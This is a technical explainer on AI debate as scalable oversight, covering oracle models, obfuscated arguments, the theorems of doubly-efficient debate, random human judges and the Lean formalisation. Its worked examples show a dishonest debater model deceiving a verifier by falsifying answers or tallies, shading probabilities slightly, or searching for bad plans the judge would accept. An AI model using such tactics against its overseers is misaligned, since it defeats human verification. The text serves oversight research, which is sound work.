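Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the middle entry for NEXP, also using polynomials over finite fields, and Chang and colleagues state that it too fails for almost every oracle. **Cross-examination**, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers, comes from *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their debate research.

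An example shows why the copies matter. Alice claims to have a timetable for an astronomical number of trains in which no two trains need the same platform at once. But trains 17, 18 and 19 all arrive at noon at a station with two platforms. If Bob challenges 17 and 18, Alice puts them on different platforms. If he challenges 18 and 19, she puts those on different platforms. She can answer a challenge to any one pair, although no timetable can give all three trains separate platforms.

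Cross-examination prevents Alice from fitting her answers to the pair of trains in dispute. Bob asks one copy of Alice about train 17 and another about train 18, and neither copy knows which pair is in dispute. Each answer can then depend only on the train, so the copies' answers form one fixed timetable. Two of the three trains must share a platform in that timetable. Bob works out which two, and the verifier needs to check only those entries, however long the timetable is.

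In the right-hand column, the verifier relies on at least one debater being honest and playing well, an assumption the table doesn't show. In the middle column, the verifier is safe even if every prover lies, and even if the two provers for NEXP agreed on their lies beforehand. Treating the judge as a black box therefore means relying on competition between the debaters instead of knowledge of the judge. Chen and colleagues object to this because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models with proper incentives to oppose each other, one of which tells the truth.

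### Must every useful result relativise?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute draws a rule of thumb from these observations, that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls this a heuristic partly because it has no exact definition of a "non-relativising result". The team also accepts that someone may find an application that breaks the rule, and would welcome one because non-relativising techniques are often more powerful.

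The rule applies where something like a human does the verifying, but not where a stronger verifier is available. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of self-proving models, developed by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which it describes as learning to output an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct. Those models work on computations that already have interactive proofs. For example, a verifier can check whether a program sorts a list by working from the code, without needing anyone's opinion of it.

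The failure of one-prover proofs for a random judge doesn't prove that they fail for a human one. People don't answer at random. They tend to give similar answers to similar questions, and a language model can predict many of them. Chang and colleagues also warn against reading too much into random oracles. They were arguing against Bennett and Gill's hypothesis that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample, since it is true without an oracle but false with almost every oracle.

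But anyone who wants to use the regularities in human judgement in a proof has to state them precisely. A verifier can't work out from "similar questions tend to get similar answers" what to do when a liar reports one wrong answer out of a million. The rule seems sensible until someone has a better description of people, because only a relativising proof can do without one.

The single prover failed on a tally over an exponential number of questions. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that a single prover does no better in general on computations short enough to carry out in full, such as the contract review that debate is meant to make less work. A *succinct argument* lets a verifier check a long computation with far less work than running it, and has to withstand only cheaters with limited computing power. In the random oracle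 model (ROM), everybody can query the same random function. The theorem rules out succinct arguments for computations that query this function themselves, even if prover and verifier may exchange many messages.

Chen and colleagues explain the intuition with a computation whose output depends on every one of the judge's answers. Suppose the output is whether the judge answers "yes" to an odd number of 1,000 questions. If a prover misreports one answer, the output is wrong. A verifier who checks answers at random has to ask the judge 667 of the questions for a two-thirds chance of catching the lie, which saves the judge little work. A second debater who knows the judge's answers can point out the false one, so the verifier needs to ask only one question. To avoid the impossibility without adding an opponent, Chen and colleagues consider only computations whose output a few wrong answers can't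 change.

### What the machine knows and the judge doesn't

The Institute's rule makes relativising necessary, but the team doesn't claim it is sufficient. A single shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out anything the debaters have learned that people haven't.

Suppose a model has read so many clinical papers that it can tell at a glance when a study's data look fabricated. A person might reach the same verdict only after a long series of comparisons with other studies. In the one-oracle theorems, the honest debater would have to write out all those comparisons, because the judge must be able to check each step.

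*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, considers the reply that such a written-out version always exists. Human and machine judgement are both computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But if the human version of an $n$-step computation takes $n^{100}$ steps, which is still polynomial, no debater will ever finish writing it.

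The post therefore adds a second oracle, written here as $O_D$, for what the debaters know. Both oracles can now return 0, 1 or $\bot$, which means "I don't know". The debaters know at least as much as the judge, so $O(z) = \bot$ whenever $O_D(z) = \bot$. The post needs two oracles because the debaters can also answer some questions that the judge can't.

The two oracles still need some connection, or the judge could never supervise anything that depends on $O_D$. The post assumes a program $M_{\text{sim}}$ that works out any of the debaters' answers by asking only the judge:

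$$M_{\text{sim}}^{O}(z) = O_D(z) \quad \text{in } O(c(|z|)) \text{ steps},$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the question and the function $c$ gives the cost of spelling out one machine intuition in steps a person can follow. (The $O$ before the bracket on the right is the usual "at most a constant times", not the judge.)

Suppose an argument takes 1,000 steps, and each step relies on a machine intuition that takes another 1,000 steps to spell out. Writing everything out would take a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes only the short version, and Bob picks one step he disputes. She spells out only that step, he picks one line of the explanation, and the judge answers at most one question about it. Alice writes 2,000 steps in total. With $k$ levels, she writes about $1{,}000k$ steps instead of $1{,}000^k$.

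This saving depends on Bob knowing which of Alice's answers to challenge. Alice can now give confident answers to questions on which $O_D$ returns $\bot$, and if just one of them is wrong, both debaters may be unable to tell which. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and even the two-level version fails because of it. The problem doesn't arise with a single deterministic oracle, because Bob can query that oracle himself and compare its answers with Alice's.

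## How does doubly-efficient debate reach a verdict from one checked step?

In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out a complete run of the judging procedure $M$. If the judge's answers are fixed and Bob can predict them, he can run $M$ himself and compare each step with what Alice wrote. Bob points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step. If reviewing a contract involves 10,000 questions for the judge, a person has to answer at most one of them.

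The paper is concerned with documents in which small details matter. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so it isn't enough to know that most passages are fine. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example in which the details were deliberate. Robert Moses held no elected office, but he drafted laws that gave him enormous power in New York State, and the legislators who passed them didn't know how much. The post suggests involving an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" in the drafting, so that a person would only have to rule on the phrase this opponent objects to.

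### Limits on time and on questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$-debate protocol as a triple of procedures $(A, B, V)$ that can all query the oracle $O$. The debaters $A$ and $B$ run in time $P_{\text{time}}$, a limit that applies only to honest debaters. The verifier $V$ runs in time $V_{\text{time}}$ and asks the judge $q$ questions. The protocol decides a language $L$ if it meets the completeness and soundness conditions for $L$ with probabilities $c$ and $s$.

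A protocol is **doubly efficient** if the honest debater and the verifier are both fast. The honest debater's time must be polynomial in the input length $n$, and the verifier's time must be at most linear in $n$ and in the length $l$ of a question to the judge. The number of questions must grow more slowly than $n$, and ideally stays constant.

The 2018 model limited only the verifier's computing time. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the honest debater has unlimited time, a protocol may require it to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model can do. Their new definition rules out such protocols and still requires the honest debater to beat an opponent with unlimited time.

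### Three theorems for a deterministic judge

Suppose $M$ takes $T$ steps, uses $S$ bits of memory and asks the judge $l$-bit questions. For a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the following protocols exist, all with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$. In the table, $O(\cdot)$ is a bound on growth, not the judge.

| Theorem | Kind of debate | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge |
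|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Plain | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| 5.3 | With cross-examination | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| 7.1 | With cross-examination, and Alice proposes a solution | $O(T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |

In all three protocols, the constant number of questions is at most one.

Theorem 5.1 uses the midpoint game from the proof of the 2018 theorem, in which Alice names the halfway snapshot and Bob disputes one of the halves. In the 2018 setting, $M$ could run for exponentially many steps, and only debaters with unlimited time could play honestly. Here $T$ is polynomial. Alice runs $M$ once and looks up each snapshot in her record. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in every round, and since the stretch halves each time, he needs fewer than $2T$ steps in total. (As printed, the protocol continues with the half that Bob did *not* dispute. This must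 be a slip, because the proof needs the other half.)

The verifier must read every snapshot that Alice names. For a run of $2^{20}$ steps with 100,000 bits of memory, that means reading 20 snapshots totaling 2 million bits, about twice the number of steps $M$ takes. The protocol would still save the judge's time, but not the verifier's. A procedure that needs much less memory would do better. Even so, the bound compares well with the best known single-prover protocol for such computations, where the time grows with $S^2$. That protocol also relies on methods that fail when $M$ consults a black box.

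Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory. With the same $2^{20}$ steps and questions of 1,000 bits, $l \log T$ is 20,000.

Theorem 7.1 covers problems where somebody has to come up with a solution before anyone can check it. Alice first writes down a proposed solution $w$, called a *witness*, and the debate is then about whether $M$ would approve it. The accepted language becomes

$$L = \{\, x : M^O(x, w) = 1 \text{ for some } w \,\}.$$

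In the caffeine example, the researcher no longer writes the plan for the meta-analysis. They ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice supplies a plan with a justification for each part. $M$ now checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. The judge decides what is "clearly correct".

The theorem gives the honest debater $w$ as an input and doesn't count the time needed to find it, so it doesn't guarantee that an honest model can find a good plan. The smaller debater time in the table seems to be another slip. The protocol is the same as for Theorem 5.3 with $w$ added to the input, and the summary of results in the 2024 conference version gives $O(T \log T)$ for both.

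### One transcript and one disputed step

The protocol behind Theorem 5.3 has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a transcript $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_T$ of the whole run of $M$ on the claim $x$. Each entry is the bit that $M$ writes at that step, and the last entry is the verdict.
2. Bob names a step $t$ that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier entries that $M$ reads at that step. Call the set of these entries $I(t)$.
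3. The verifier reads the entries in $I(t)$, works out what $M$ should write next, and compares the result with $a_t$. If the step is a question to the judge, the verifier asks the judge. Alice wins if the entry is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

The published protocol leaves two checks implicit. First, Alice's last entry must be 1. Otherwise, she could defend a false claim with an accurate transcript that ends in "reject", and Bob would have no faulty step to name. Second, the verifier must be able to tell whether Bob has named the right entries for $I(t)$, since a dishonest Bob could name the wrong ones. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues address both for circuits. Bob may object to the final output, and everyone knows in advance which gates feed into which.

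Suppose a contract has five passages. $M$ queries the judge on whether each passage is acceptable, keeps a running tally of the "yes" answers, and accepts the contract if the tally reaches four. This judge approves only three passages, so $M$ rejects the contract, and Alice has to cheat to claim that it accepts. The table shows the true run and two ways to cheat. Each cell gives the judge's answer and then the tally.

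| | True run of $M$ | Alice changes an answer | Alice changes the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | yes, 1 | yes, 1 | yes, 1 |
| Passage 2 | yes, 2 | yes, 2 | yes, 2 |
| Passage 3 | no, 2 | *yes*, 3 | no, *3* |
| Passage 4 | yes, 3 | yes, 4 | yes, 4 |
| Passage 5 | no, 3 | no, 4 | no, 4 |
| Verdict | reject | accept | accept |

If Alice changes the answer about passage 3, Bob points to that answer. The verifier asks the judge about passage 3, hears "no", and declares Bob the winner. If she changes the tally, Bob points to the tally, and the verifier can see without asking the judge that 2 plus a "no" is not 3.

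Bob should name the *first* entry that differs from the true run. In the middle column, every tally from passage 3 onwards differs from the true run, but each one follows correctly from the entries before it. If Bob objected to the tally of 3, the verifier would add a "yes" to 2, get 3, and rule for Alice.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let $y$ be the true transcript, the one $M$ writes when $O$ answers its questions. Each entry follows from $x$ and earlier entries by a rule $y_t = f_t(y_{I(t)})$, where $f_t$ is either a mechanical step of $M$ or the judge's answer to the question written in the entries $I(t)$.

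- **Completeness:** If $x$ is in the language, Alice writes $a = y$, which ends in 1. Whichever step $t$ Bob names, $a_t = f_t(a_{I(t)})$, so the verifier finds no fault and Alice wins.
- **Soundness:** If $x$ is not in the language, then $y_T = 0$. Alice has to write $a_T = 1$ or lose immediately, so $a$ and $y$ differ somewhere. Let $t$ be the first place where they differ. All earlier entries agree, so $f_t(a_{I(t)}) = f_t(y_{I(t)}) = y_t \neq a_t$. Bob names $t$, the verifier finds the fault, and Alice loses.

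Alice and Bob each run $M$ once. The factor of $\log T$ in their time comes from tracking a position in memory, which takes about $\log T$ bits to write down. The verifier reads at most about $l$ entries and needs about $\log T$ bits to locate each one.

Bob can object to a question under the same rule that lets him object to an answer. If Alice misquotes passage 3 and reports the judge's true answer about the misquoted version, Bob points to the misquotation. Questions need checking because a later question may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues, who work with a single prover instead of two debaters, can check a reported answer with one call to the oracle, but they need extra machinery to check that the prover posed the right question.

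Cross-examination matters less here than in the timetable example, where Alice could change her story to fit each challenge. Here she has to write the entire transcript before Bob names a step, so she can't adapt it. The 2023 paper defines cross-examination to allow both questioning separate copies of a debater and reading only part of the transcript. This protocol needs only the selective reading. With a language model, a developer could also delete the earlier messages from the model's context and ask for the one entry the verifier needs.

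The idea of checking one step between two competing provers also appears outside AI. In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that Canetti and others studied a similar model in 2013, for people who hand computations to servers they don't trust.

The same paper describes the protocol's main drawback, which is that Alice has to write everything down. Suppose she has written a large change to some software. In a debate that examines objections as they come up, Bob might claim that one function returns a wrong value, and the two might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is in use. Alice would never have to discuss the rest of the code. Under the 2023 protocol, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

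### What the proof assumes about the judge

The proof uses the judge at four points: when it treats $y$ as *the* true transcript, when Alice writes $y$ down, when Bob compares her transcript with his own, and when the verifier asks the judge about the disputed entry. These uses, and the plan to train models on the protocol and then deploy them, require five assumptions.

1. *The judge answers every question.* $M$ can't get past a question that has no answer, so a single "I don't know" leaves the rest of $y$ undefined. A reviewer who can't tell from the write-up whether a study had a control group must say "yes" or "no" anyway, unless $M$ includes an instruction for that case.
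2. *The judge gives the same answer each time.* Otherwise, Alice and Bob could both run $M$ honestly and get different transcripts. The same paper has a version of the protocol for judges whose answers are random.
3. *The answer depends only on the question.* The function $O$ takes the $l$ bits of the question as its input and nothing else. In the proof, $y_t$ is the answer that the judge would give in an ordinary run of $M$, but the verifier asks for it after Bob has claimed that Alice's answer is false. If the judge becomes more suspicious when somebody objects, Alice can lose on an entry that was true.
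4. *Both debaters can predict the answers.* Alice has to get all of them right. Bob has to be right about every entry up to Alice's first false one.
5. *The judge doesn't change between training and use.* The theorems have a single $O$ throughout. If reviewers adopt a stricter idea of a "clear flaw" after the models have finished training, the models will go on predicting the old answers.

The third assumption is stronger than it looks. Holland and colleagues point out that the framing of evidence can affect how people interpret it, even when the evidence is true. One could restore the assumption by including the context in the question, so that the judge sees passage 3 together with everything that bears on it, but this makes $l$ larger. If the judge needs the whole contract to rule on one passage, they still answer only one question but have to read the whole contract first.

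Theorem 7.1 relies more heavily on the same assumption. When $M$ and $x$ are fixed, the honest Alice can write only one transcript, so she has no control over the wording. If she also proposes the solution, she may have many good plans to choose from, and she writes the justifications the judge reads.

### Training with human raters and use without them

In the 2023 paper, different people and machines play the part of $O$ at different times. In training, two language models debate each other many times. Alice's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier outputs 1, and Bob's is the probability that it outputs 0. The models predict the judge's answers from their original training data and earlier debates, while a human rater answers the verifier's question.

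Suppose training uses a million debates, each about a contract that raises 10,000 questions. Running $M$ in full for every contract would take 10 billion human answers, while the debates would take at most a million.

In the conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict accurately, but say they do not assume that the debaters report their predictions honestly. They include actual people to make sure that the trained models make decisions people would agree with. Their theorems show that the honest side has a winning strategy it can carry out in a reasonable time. The theorems do not show that training will find this strategy, and the paper's conclusion about honest models begins with "if training succeeds".

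Once the models are in use, they still run the debate, but no human checks whether Bob's objections are justified. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, so Bob would block good contracts if he objected too often and let a bad one through if he missed a flaw.

The judge's answers therefore affect a deployed system only through what the models learned about them. Let $\hat{O}$ be the models' predictions of those answers. If Alice and Bob share these predictions and otherwise play honestly, the accepted claims belong to $L(M, \hat{O})$, which may differ from $L(M, O)$. The theorems avoid this difference by giving the debaters access to $O$ itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overstate real systems' abilities, and they leave open whether debaters with only an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

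### An error rate of 0.1% in three different places

Suppose a run of $M$ asks the judge 10,000 questions and 0.1% of the answers are wrong, or about ten in a full run. The consequences depend on whose answers are wrong. The figures that follow are illustrative, not taken from the literature, and assume that errors on different questions are independent.

| Where the errors are | Consequence | Probability |
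|---|---|---|
| The judge's fixed answers differ from the intended ones | The protocol works, but the accepted language may be wrong | 99.995% that at least one answer differs |
| Alice is honest, but her predictions differ from the judge's answers, and Bob knows where | Alice loses | 99.995% |
| The judge makes a fresh mistake on the one question that the verifier asks | The honest debater loses | 0.1% |

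If $O$ differs from the intended answers $O^*$, the honest side still wins every time, as it did with the judge who thought 91 was prime. Whether the verdict is the intended one depends on $M$. Suppose all 10,000 answers about a contract should be "yes", and $M$ accepts the contract only if they all are. If the judge gets each answer right with probability 0.999, independently, the probability of getting them all right is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%, so $M$ will almost certainly reject the contract. But if $M$ requires only a majority and 9,000 answers should be "yes", ten mistakes don't change the verdict.

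A witness makes such mistakes easier to exploit, because Alice can search for a bad plan that the judge would accept. If a randomly chosen bad plan has a one-in-a-million chance of passing this judge's full review, and Alice can search ten million of them, she should expect to find about ten that would pass. Once such a plan exists, the claim is in the accepted language, and Bob has no winning reply however well he debates.

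An honest debater can lose because of her own prediction errors. Suppose Alice is honest but mispredicts, on average, ten of the judge's 10,000 answers. If Bob knows which predictions are wrong, he names one, the verifier asks the judge, and Alice loses. She avoids this only if she makes no errors in that run, which again has a probability of about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of predicting all 10,000 answers correctly, she would need an error rate of about one in a million.

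A majority rule doesn't help Alice. If 9,000 of the 10,000 answers are "yes", ten wrong predictions don't change the final verdict, but she still loses the debate if any one of them is disputed. The verifier checks only whether the disputed entry is right, not whether it affects the verdict. At least under this protocol, a procedure that tolerates the judge's mistakes therefore doesn't protect the honest debater from her own.

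An honest Bob has a similar problem. If Alice lies about one answer and he mispredicts roughly ten others, he will see about eleven entries that he would have written differently, only one of which is false. If he can't tell his own mistakes from her lie, he has about a one-in-eleven chance of naming the right entry. If she puts her lie where Bob has made the same mistake, he won't see it.

All this depends on what Bob knows. If he doesn't know where Alice's mistakes are and challenges one of the 10,000 answers at random, he finds a mistake in only one debate in a thousand. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, he probably makes the same mistakes as she does and will tend not to challenge them. This protects an honest Alice, but it also leaves the errors in $\hat{O}$ uncorrected. Training could change that, because Bob is rewarded when a lucky challenge succeeds and may learn which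 kinds of questions Alice gets wrong.

Random mistakes in answering are much less serious. Suppose the judge has a settled answer to every question, which both debaters know, but has a 0.1% chance of misstating it each time it is asked. The verifier asks only one question, so the honest side loses 0.1% of the time. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about three in a million.

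In this case, the debate can be more reliable than running $M$ in full. Suppose the judge's settled answer is "yes" to all 10,000 questions on which the contract needs a "yes". In a full run, the judge has 10,000 chances to slip, and the contract will fail 99.995% of the time. In the debate, it fails only if the judge slips on the passage Bob picks.

The 0.1% figure also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every question. Suppose instead that the judge is always right on 9,980 questions and has a 50% chance of error on each of the other 20. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but Bob can pick one of those 20 and win half the time. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer wouldn't help Alice, because each answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

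## What survives when the judge's answers are random?

If a judge answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half, an honest Alice has no single answer to write down, but she can give the probability of a "yes". In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol for random judges, Alice states such a probability at every step. If Bob disputes one, the verifier asks the judge that question many times and compares the fraction of "yes" answers with her figure.

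The judge in this model is a *stochastic* oracle. Each question $z$ has a fixed probability $\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1]$ of getting a "yes", and each answer is independent of all others, including earlier answers to the same question.

### A language that belongs to a population

When the judge's answers are random, the verdict of the judging procedure $M$ is random too. Under the definition of the accepted language, $M$ accepts claims in the language with probability above 2/3 and all others with probability below 1/3. A claim that $M$ accepts half the time meets neither condition, so the theorem for random judges doesn't cover it. Strictly, $M$ decides a language only if no claim's acceptance probability falls between 1/3 and 2/3. But the proof treats each claim separately, so claims in that gap don't weaken the guarantee for the others.

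A developer can narrow the gap by running $M$ 101 times and taking the majority verdict. Any claim that a single run accepts with probability above about 52% then counts as accepted. But majority voting also makes the verdict on a close claim more sensitive to small changes in the judge's answers, which increases the resources the debate needs.

In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as asking a randomly chosen person. The probability of a "yes" is then the share of raters who would say "yes", so the accepted language depends on the population of raters. If a company replaces its statisticians with students as raters, the set of accepted claims may change even though $M$ stays the same.

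This language can even contain claims that every rater rejects. Suppose the claim is that at least one of three studies is free of flaws, and $M$ makes one query for each of ten possible flaws in each study. Every rater finds exactly one flaw in each study, but raters split evenly over which one, so only 10% of them see any given flaw. Any rater who answered all 30 queries would reject the claim. But if a different rater answers each query, a study passes all ten tests with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and at least one of the three passes with probability 72%, so the claim is in the language.

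Since $M$ may toss coins, it could instead pick one rater at random at the start and ask that person all 30 questions. It would then reject the claim every time. But the debaters would have to predict individual raters' answers, which is probably harder than predicting what share of a group will say "yes".

### Small lies that add up

Suppose $M$ asks 1,000 questions and accepts a claim only if every answer is "yes". If 99.8% of raters say "yes" to each question, $M$ accepts with probability $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5%, so the claim is outside the language. Alice asserts that 99.99% say "yes" to each question, in which case $M$ would accept with probability of about 90%. Each of her 1,000 figures is off by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the verifier checks only one of them. To catch her, it would need enough answers to distinguish two "no"s per thousand from one per ten thousand.

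Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict $M$ to procedures for which small errors can't add up to much. A procedure $M$ is **K-Lipschitz** at the oracle $O$ if, for any other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x \left|\mathbb{P}[M^O(x)=1] - \mathbb{P}[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \sup_z \left|\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1] - \mathbb{P}[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The left side is the largest change in any claim's chance of acceptance when $O'$ replaces $O$. The right side is $K$ times the largest change in any question's chance of a "yes". For a procedure that asks one question and returns the answer, $K$ is about 1.

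If $M$ accepts only when all $T$ answers are "yes", and each answer is almost certain to be "yes", then $K$ is about $T$. With 1,000 answers, lowering each answer's probability of "yes" from 100% to 99.99% lowers the chance of acceptance from 100% to about 90.5%, a change roughly 950 times as large. The ratio approaches 1,000 as the change in each probability gets smaller.

A majority over many answers, each "yes" with probability 3/4, is much less sensitive. The majority is almost always "yes" until that probability falls close to 1/2, a drop of about 1/4. The chance of acceptance can't fall by more than 1, so the ratio of its fall to the drop in probability stays below about 4, however many answers $M$ collects.

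A majority vote becomes sensitive again when raters split evenly. For 1,001 answers that are each "yes" with probability 1/2, $K$ is about 25, and it grows with the square root of the number of answers. Because the definition takes the largest change over all claims $x$, one evenly split claim raises $K$ for the whole procedure, including claims that are not close to a tie.

### The caffeine review as a debate

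Theorem 6.2 in the 2023 paper covers any language that a $K$-Lipschitz procedure decides in $T$ steps with $l$-bit questions. It guarantees a debate protocol with cross-examination in which:

- the honest debater's time is $O(K^2 T \log T)$;
- the verifier's time is $O(K^2 + l \log T)$;
- the judge answers $O(K^2)$ questions;
- completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the meta-analysis on caffeine and learning. One instruction in the researcher's plan is to discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and raters may disagree about whether a particular study has one. The debate goes through the plan one step at a time:

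1. Alice states a probability $\hat{p}_t$ for the step. Here, she gives a probability of 3/4 that a rater would say the study has a clear flaw.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part of the sum. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33.
3. They record a "yes" if the result is at most $\hat{p}_t$ and a "no" otherwise. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the record says that the study has a flaw, and Alice leaves it out.
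4. Bob either lets the step stand or aborts the debate by objecting to Alice's probability.
5. If he objects, the verifier puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the fraction who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

If Bob objects to a mechanical step, the verifier still checks it without asking anyone.

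The joint draw in step 2 stops either debater from choosing the answers. If at least one of them picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever the other does. The protocol uses separate copies of the debaters here, because a debater who saw the other's number first could pick their own to get any result they wanted.

Bob can object only to the probability Alice claims. If her 3/4 is right and the draw goes against him, he has no valid complaint, just as losing a fair coin toss doesn't show that the coin was biased.

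### Why the protocol works

The protocol sets a precision parameter $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$. An honest Alice estimates each probability to within $1/(8d)$. An honest Bob objects if her figure differs from his estimate by $1/(2d)$ or more. The verifier rules against Alice if the measured fraction differs from her figure by $1/(4d)$ or more. The gaps between these three thresholds leave room for each party's sampling error.

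Suppose Alice shades her probabilities by less than $1/d$ at each step and Bob lets them all pass. The record then looks like a run of $M$ with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are all within $1/d$ of the real ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the chance of acceptance by less than $K/d$, which is at most 1/150. (The argument needs the record so far to count as part of each question. Otherwise, Alice could claim different probabilities for the same question at different points, and no single alternative judge would match her claims.)

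For a claim outside the language, the proof adds up everything that could help Alice:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{3}}_{M \text{ accepts anyway}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{150}}_{\text{small lies}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{25}}_{\text{a large lie escapes}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{50}}_{\text{Bob objects wrongly}} = \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

Bob therefore wins at least 3/5 of the time. A similar calculation gives an honest Alice at least 3/5 for claims in the language.

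Theorem 7.2 extends this to the version in which the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice supplies the plan. The resource bounds and probabilities stay the same, provided that the honest debater receives a good plan as input. A claim is in the language if $M$ accepts some plan for it with probability above 2/3, and out of it if $M$ accepts each plan with probability below 1/3. If $M$ accepts the best plan for a false claim with probability 40%, the theorem's guarantee no longer covers that claim, even if $M$ almost always rejects every other plan.

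### Twenty million answers

When $K$ doesn't grow with $T$, the number of questions for the judge is constant. In the introduction to the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a "constant amount of human judgement", but the constant is large. When Bob objects, the verifier draws

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$$

answers. For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $d^2$ is 22,500, so $r$ is about 19.9 million. At a minute per answer, that comes to about 330,000 hours, or 166 years of full-time work, to settle one objection in one debate.

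| Procedure | $K$ | Verifier's tolerance | Answers to settle one objection | Answers to run $M$ once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question and return the answer | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million | 1 |
| Majority of 1,001 answers, each "yes" with probability 3/4 | up to 4 | 1/2,400 | 318 million | 1,001 |
| All of 1,000 near-certain answers must be "yes" | 1,000 | 1/600,000 | 20 trillion | 1,000 |

In all three cases, running $M$ in full takes much less human effort than the debate. It is also more reliable, since one run gives the right verdict with probability above 2/3, while the debate guarantees only 3/5. With these constants and $K = 4$, the debate saves human effort on an objection only if $M$ asks more than 318 million questions. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the general condition for a saving is that $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For comparison, the 2026 model of Brown-Cohen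 and colleagues has no random judge, and its verifier reads 23 bits to check a circuit of a million gates.

The tolerance may be a bigger obstacle than the number of answers. If Alice says that 75% of raters see a flaw in the caffeine study, then with $K = 1$ she wins the dispute only when the true share is between 74.83% and 75.17%. If it is 75.5%, 20 million answers are enough to detect the difference, and she will lose. An honest debater therefore has to predict human opinion to within a small fraction of a percentage point on every question that Bob might dispute.

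The verifier asks a question only if Bob objects, but objections may not be rare. If the latest answer in the record guarantees that Alice will win, Bob will lose by staying silent, so objecting can't leave him worse off. A developer could penalize failed objections, but this changes the payoffs, and someone would have to check that the honest side still does better.

The proof requires so many answers partly because its bounds are loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million. Accepting a smaller advantage reduces the number further. If $d$ is $12K$ instead of $150K$, the same proof still gives the honest side a better than even chance, and for $K = 1$ the verifier needs about 21,000 answers with a tolerance of about two percentage points. That is a thousand times fewer than the proof originally required, but still a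 lot of people to ask about one study.

A fixed pool of raters would further reduce the number of questions the verifier has to ask. If the population is 1,000 people, each with a settled opinion on every question, the verifier can ask each of them once and get the exact share. The accepted language is then defined by the opinions of those 1,000 people. If they are meant to represent a whole profession, their share on a question like the caffeine one would typically differ from the profession's by more than a percentage point through sampling error alone.

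### The machine-checked version

The 2024 conference version has the same constants as the 2023 preprint. A third version of the theorem is written in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that its constants differ from the printed ones and advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. According to the accompanying documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory use or other computing time.

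The Lean version also measures sensitivity separately for each claim. An evenly split claim therefore no longer raises $K$ for all the others, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

Irving (2023) posted the core of the code on a forum for Lean users, in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, and called the theorem "fairly simple". In his code, the protocol makes the random draw, so Alice and Bob don't have to pick numbers. A reader in another thread with the same title asked about the 3/5 figures, and Irving replied that they are probabilities of success and only need to be above 1/2.

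Checking by computer is useful because proofs in this field sometimes contain mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that three of the current authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early preprint on prover-estimator debate, a later protocol. But Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it can't check whether real raters make independent errors.

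### When judges make the same mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Theorem 6.2 only "partially addresses" the problem of a flawed judge. It handles random errors that average out over more answers. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the judges always agree, the majority is no more accurate than one judge.

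| Number of judges | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if all judges share the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99999% | 60% |

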